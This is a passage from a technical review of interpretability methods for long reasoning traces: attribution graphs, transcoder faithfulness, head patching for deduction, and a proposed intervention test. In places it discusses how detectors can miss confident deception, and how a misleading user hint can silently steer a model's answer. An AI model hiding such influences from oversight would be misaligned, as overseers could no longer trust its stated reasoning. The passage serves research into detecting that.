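The small graphs also include only features at selected tokens within the sentence, so they can't show influence from the question or earlier sentences, which is some of the most important evidence. In the cosine example, the graph for the sentence that gives 0.8 would have no node for the user's "4". CIE-Scorer may still be a useful detector, but it can't identify what the model relied on when it wrote such a sentence.

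### Heads that choose the next deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, study attention heads directly, without transcoders or frozen attention. They gave four open models a list of facts and rules, with worked examples in a compact notation. At each step, the model chooses a known fact, decides whether to add another, chooses a rule, and writes the conclusion.

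Most tokens in these traces were easy to predict. The models gave probabilities below 0.8 mainly to tokens that selected a fact, ended the selection of facts, or selected a rule. These tokens also determine how the reasoning continues.

To find which heads contributed to each choice, Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact or rule in the prompt so that a different token became correct. They then ran the model on the changed prompt while restoring one head's output from the original run. If the change lowers the probability of the original token from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the head raises it to 0.4, the head has an effect of 0.3. One head in Llama 3.1 8B had an average effect of more than 0.3 on the choice of rule. The heads that read facts and rules were generally in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices.

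Removing about 3% of the heads, chosen by these scores, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to almost zero in all four models. The models kept writing in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense. Removing the same share of heads at random did much less damage.

This is strong evidence that the models need these heads for deduction. The evidence for each head's specific role is weaker, because the researchers switched the heads off at every token, including those in the prompt. Removing all these heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than removing random heads did, so their function isn't limited to deduction. The study leaves out MLPs and doesn't show which features the heads read or copied.

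*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) takes a similar approach to studying one small model on word problems. It groups reasoning tokens by part of speech and notes that another grouping could change which heads rank highest. It describes its result as a set of overlapping components that support reasoning rather than a complete reasoning circuit.

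### Which tokens are worth tracing?

Feature graphs of models trained for long reasoning are still rare. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, described earlier, keeps such graphs small by showing only what reasoning training changed. The nodes are tokens, logits and the features of the added networks, and the rest of the model only connects them. The graph for a "Wait" in the middle of the model's reasoning looked similar to the graph for a case where a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model.

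This is a good way to study a behavior that training added. But the same study found that the original neurons of the base and reasoning models fell into similar categories, which suggests that training changed relatively little of the overall computation. If so, these graphs leave out the parts of the model that do most of the computation in a typical reasoning step. For example, a subtraction that the base model could already do would hardly appear in them.

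The other studies differ in how they chose what to trace.

| Work | Length of trace | What was traced | How it was chosen | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's calculations | A few lines | Single tokens | By the researchers | Frozen |
| CRV | About four labelled steps per arithmetic expression | One token per step | Always the last | Frozen by default in the software |
| CIE-Scorer | Not stated | One token per sentence, with a few others as sources | By entropy and necessity | Frozen |
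| Heads for deduction | Several short steps | Three kinds of choice | By low confidence | Not frozen |

Selecting tokens by uncertainty finds places where the model could easily have written something else, but it can miss confident mistakes and confident deception. If the user's hint led Haiku to give 0.8 a very high probability, a filter for high entropy would have discarded the token that revealed the hint's influence.

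Testing replacements, as CIE-Scorer does, takes relatively little compute. In a 5,000-token trace with 25-token sentences, testing half of the tokens would require generating about 30,000 new ones. Resampling every sentence 100 times and continuing each sample to the answer would require about a thousand times as many. But CIE-Scorer uses only the current sentence and the predictions right after it, so it could miss a plan that takes effect much later.

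Researchers could first compare whole steps to decide which part of a trace to examine. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that the first and last steps had a special influence, and that models may refer back to the question in the middle and later stages of their reasoning. These would be reasonable places to start a graph. Tracing a few random steps as well would help show whether the comparison had missed something important.

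### Was the answer already decided?

Features for an answer can be active long before the model writes it, but this doesn't prove that the model has selected that answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude Haiku writing the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break, before the model starts the second line. Only one of these words can end the line, so an active feature may represent only a candidate.

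Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed its plan and wrote a line that ended in "habit". Similar changes at other tokens did not affect the last word, so the features at the line break helped determine the ending. The plan covered only one line, and the researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

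The CRV researchers also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step they wanted to classify. Classifying the step from these graphs gave an AUROC of 86.0% for arithmetic, 68.7% for Boolean expressions and 70.3% for GSM8K. On GSM8K, this was as good as waiting until the model had finished the step.

A graph can contain signs of a mistake that the model hasn't made yet, but these signs could simply reflect how hard the problem is. The model solved 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators and only 53% of those with ten, so a classifier that recognized long expressions would predict mistakes better than chance, even if no particular mistake was certain. Resampling the next step could show whether the graph showed a mistake that was close to settled (if the model repeats it in 95 of 100 attempts, for example) or only a risk of one (if the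 model repeats it in 20).

Forcing the model to answer immediately, which Bogdan and colleagues compared with resampling, is also a common test of whether it decided its answer in advance. If the forced answer matches the final one, the remaining steps may seem unnecessary. In the tests of CIE-Scorer, this method agreed with the human labels on 72% of algebra traces but on only 35% to 46% of traces in the other three datasets. The mismatch isn't surprising, because a model can have the right answer early and then genuinely check it, and might have changed the answer if it had found an error.

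The cosine calculation comes closest to showing an answer fixed in advance, because whenever the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's final answer changed to match. This shows where the answer came from, but not when it became fixed. There may be no single moment, since Macar and colleagues found that the effect of a misleading hint usually built up gradually over the trace.

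## How can a graph of a long trace be checked?

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and the original model may reach the same answer by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues measure how well the two models' mechanisms agree, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, by changing something inside both models and comparing the effects. A low reconstruction error can't substitute for this test.

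### Correct outputs from the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs through a different computation, just as two programs can sort every list correctly with different algorithms. The layer in the paper takes the absolute value of each number in a list independently. A transcoder trained on this layer normally learns the right solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, which begins with three 1's and is otherwise zero. The transcoder learned a feature for that particular list, which matches nothing in the original layer, because one active feature is sparser than three.

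As an invented example, suppose this feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list it correctly writes 1, 1, 1. If we lower the first number to 0.5, the original layer gives 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A graph of this transcoder would wrongly show that the second output depends on the first input. Reasoning traces contain many repeated stock phrases, so transcoders trained on them might learn features of this kind.

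Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge if it has to match the original after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have more room, since one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a model built by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

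where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. According to the LessWrong post about these experiments, the first layer detects differences within each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Here *f*, *g* and *h* are the other three difference detectors, and *i* is the answer. A CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

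Intervening on *e* reveals the difference. When *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, *e*, *g* and the answer are all 1. Setting *e* to 0 before the second layer changes the original model's answer to 0. The CLT's graph has no path through *e*, so it predicts the answer will stay at 1.

The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes activating another feature much more than adding outputs to an already active one. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4.

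The evidence from real language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers. A CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also shift activity to early layers, so these patterns don't prove that these CLTs skipped real steps.

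One reader of the post asked for inputs on which the CLT gives wrong outputs, since a hidden difference in mechanism may not matter otherwise. The reply was that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. That is true, but the objection has some force when a graph is meant to predict what a model will do. Another reader, training CLTs for Qwen 3, changed the sparsity penalty to sum the decoder lengths layer by layer and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This is weak evidence that the proposed cause is incomplete.

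Per-layer transcoders have problems too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines their Jacobians, the matrices that record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely match a single original neuron. The remaining features had a similarity of about 0.05, and most did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

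Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may not be the right goal. Olah expects neurons that represent several features at once to blur the Jacobian, and a transcoder shouldn't copy that blur. He still suggests training transcoders to match the Jacobian more closely, which removed the false feature in his example. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* covers only small changes, so it doesn't test faithfulness under larger interventions.

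*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids the uncertainty about real models by using a testbed whose true features are known. It shows that a reconstruction can be almost perfect while its parts are noticeably off. A transcoder had a normalized error of 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder did much worse, with a similarity of 0.465.

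### Perturbing both models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that matching outputs tests behavior, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always behave alike. Interventions on the original model provide further evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, in the original 18-layer model. For each pair of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second, according to the graph, with the relative change in the second feature's activation when the first was off. The average Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order, and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to the measured one.

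They switched a feature off with a method they call constrained patching. They recalculated the MLP outputs without the feature's contribution in its own layer and the next two, held those outputs at the new values, and let the later MLPs respond normally. The result is good evidence that the graphs rank nearby effects sensibly. It doesn't test whether an effect is positive or negative, because influence scores use absolute values. It also doesn't show that the effect sizes are accurate, because the ranking can be correct even when the sizes are badly wrong.

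Another experiment compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. The researchers changed the residual stream at one token, for example by adding a random direction or altering an earlier feature, and measured how each model's activations shifted in later layers. One layer later, the two models' shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The sizes of the shifts were about right at that layer, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 however the shifts are scaled.

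Agreement worsened with each additional layer. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes sometimes became extremely different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalization. Larger CLTs were slightly less faithful in direction, even though they reconstruct activations better. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs.

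These errors build up over layers, and within one graph an effect passes through at most as many layers as the model has, whether its cause is ten tokens back or 4,000. So the graph isn't necessarily less accurate for the more distant cause. But the effect of an early step may spread over thousands of positions and then come together again at the answer. An experiment that changes one token in a short text can't show how accurate the replacement model is when that happens.

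The published case studies look more successful than these measurements suggest, partly because their tests are less demanding. Researchers usually changed a whole supernode and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of to zero.

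### Why the next-token match doesn't multiply

The full replacement model's 50% next-token match was measured only on tokens that the 18-layer original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Other test sets give very different figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the paper's own task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT trained on GPT-2 Small. The models and texts differ, so these figures don't show which transcoder is best.

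Multiplying 0.5 by itself 20 times, which gives about one in a million, doesn't give the right chance of matching 20 tokens in a row in a long trace. Many of the trace's tokens are easy ones that the filter would have removed. If 80% were easy and matched 99% of the time, and the rest matched 50% of the time, the overall rate would be 89%. Mismatches also aren't independent. When researchers run the replacement model over a finished trace, it receives the original model's text at every position, so a wrong prediction at token 100 doesn't change the input for token 101.

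When the replacement model generates its own text, a mismatch changes what follows, but the mismatch might only be a synonym that leads to the same answer. Attribution graphs use the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on every token because the errors are added back. The 50% figure shows how much the transcoder misses, but it isn't the probability that a graph is right.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* comes closest to a test on long traces. Its replacement models wrote complete reasoning traces, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25, a set of competition problems. These traces were about as long as the original reasoning model's, and the replacement models recovered much of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. This is encouraging, since small errors could easily have derailed such long texts. However, the adapters replace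 only what reasoning training changed in the MLPs. The test also measures behavior, so it doesn't show whether the adapters' features work the way the original model's do.

### Effects that frozen attention guarantees

Some interventions are almost certain to agree with the graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B. The edge between them is A's activation times a fixed weight. If researchers switch A off and keep attention frozen, they remove that same product from B's input. Ameisen and colleagues write that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and are guaranteed to be if the intervention ends at the layer where B takes its input.

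In the toy example about Austin, switching off "Texas" lowers the input to "say Austin" by 1.6, which only repeats the calculation behind the edge. The graph also predicts that the logit will lose another 2.4 through "say Austin". This prediction could be wrong, because it holds only if the original model's MLP responds to the missing input as the transcoder does. Tests should therefore report effects that pass through at least one other feature separately from direct effects.

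Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in their perturbation experiments, both in the local replacement model and in the original model they compared it with. This is a fair test of what the graph covers, but it can't reveal a cause that works by changing where heads attend. Repeating the intervention with attention free to change shows its effect in the original model under normal conditions. If the frozen run agrees with the graph and the free run doesn't, the likely reason is that attention changed, possibly because other heads compensated for the intervention.

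### Checks against known mechanisms

Researchers can also trace a behavior whose circuit they already understand. Goodfire did this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The CLT had relevant features, but one of the most influential mainly promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even when the war had started in 1790.

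This could mean the CLT uses a different mechanism. But the researchers chose features from a single graph, displayed a hand-picked selection, and measured each feature's direct effect on the logits separately. Several features together might still make the right comparison.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders. Researchers have tested behavior on long traces and mechanisms on short ones, but none of the critiques and replications described here tests mechanistic faithfulness on a trace of thousands of tokens.

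### A test for long traces

A suitable test would start with a finished trace, an early step, and a later token that the step supposedly affects. Before intervening, researchers would write down which features they will change, in which layers and by how much, and what the graph predicts. They would then change those features at the early step in the original model and compare four runs.

| Run | Text after the early step | Attention | Causes measured |
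|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen replay | Held fixed | Frozen | Hidden route with the original attention patterns |
| Free replay | Held fixed | Free | Hidden route, including changes in attention |
| Regeneration | Written anew | Free | Hidden and visible routes together |
| Text transfer | Altered sentence given to the unmodified model, which finishes the trace | Free | Visible route through that sentence |

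An intervention can affect later steps through the written text only if the model regenerates that text, not if the text is held fixed. Text transfer tests an altered sentence without changing the model's activations, so any effect must come from that sentence.

In the pen problem, a test that keeps the written text fixed would make the "seven" features look much less important than a test that regenerates it. The model wrote "12 − 5 = 7" and then "7 + 2 = 9". The "seven" features at the equals sign in the subtraction added 0.5 to the logit for "9", so suppressing them while keeping the written "7" should lower that logit by about 0.5. But the same features also help produce the "7". Suppose the graph for the "7" predicts that suppressing them will lower its logit by 2. If "8" is the only alternative, the probability of "7" drops from 90% to 55%, so the model should write "8" in 45% of regenerated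 traces and probably end with 10.

Checking a graph by regenerating traces requires many samples. When the true rates are near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between 100 traces with the intervention and 100 without it. Detecting smaller effects would require more traces.

The predictions also need controls, because changing almost anything in a model may disturb a long calculation. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that methods for selecting parts of a network can perform well even on networks with random weights. A random-feature control would suppress other features at the same step and in the same layers, with similar activations and vector lengths. A random-step control would make an equally large change at another step about as far from the answer. If suppressing the chosen features lowers accuracy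 by 35 points and each control lowers it by 30, little of the effect is specific to the features the graph identified.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a similar idea in a toy model. It divides an intervention's effect on its target by its effect on everything else, and a ratio near 1 indicates general damage. In a reasoning trace, the target could be the number a step produces, and the comparison could include unrelated numbers and the model's ability to write coherent sentences.

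An intervention can fail even when the graph is right. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing most CLT features one at a time had no effect, because other features had the same function. The test should therefore include groups of features with similar roles. It should also include features that the graph ranks low, since a large effect from one of them would reveal a cause the graph had missed.

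Shan and colleagues used several parts of this design in their counting experiments. They chose the layer for one intervention on 20 inputs and evaluated the intervention on separate ones, which avoids reporting whichever layer happens to work best. When they moved internal states between runs, they held the preceding text fixed and compared the results with those of same-sized changes in unrelated directions. The same controls would work for an attribution graph, though these experiments didn't test one.

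The interventions would take a manageable amount of compute. If a trace has 4,000 tokens left to write, 100 continuations for each condition take 400,000 tokens. One chosen intervention, ten random-feature controls, ten random-step controls and an unmodified baseline would together take 8.8 million tokens, less than a third of what resampling every sentence of a similar trace 100 times would take. The replays add only one pass over the existing text for each intervention. Building the graph would be harder, but researchers could trace only the most influential nodes and test whether even that partial graph predicts better than the controls.
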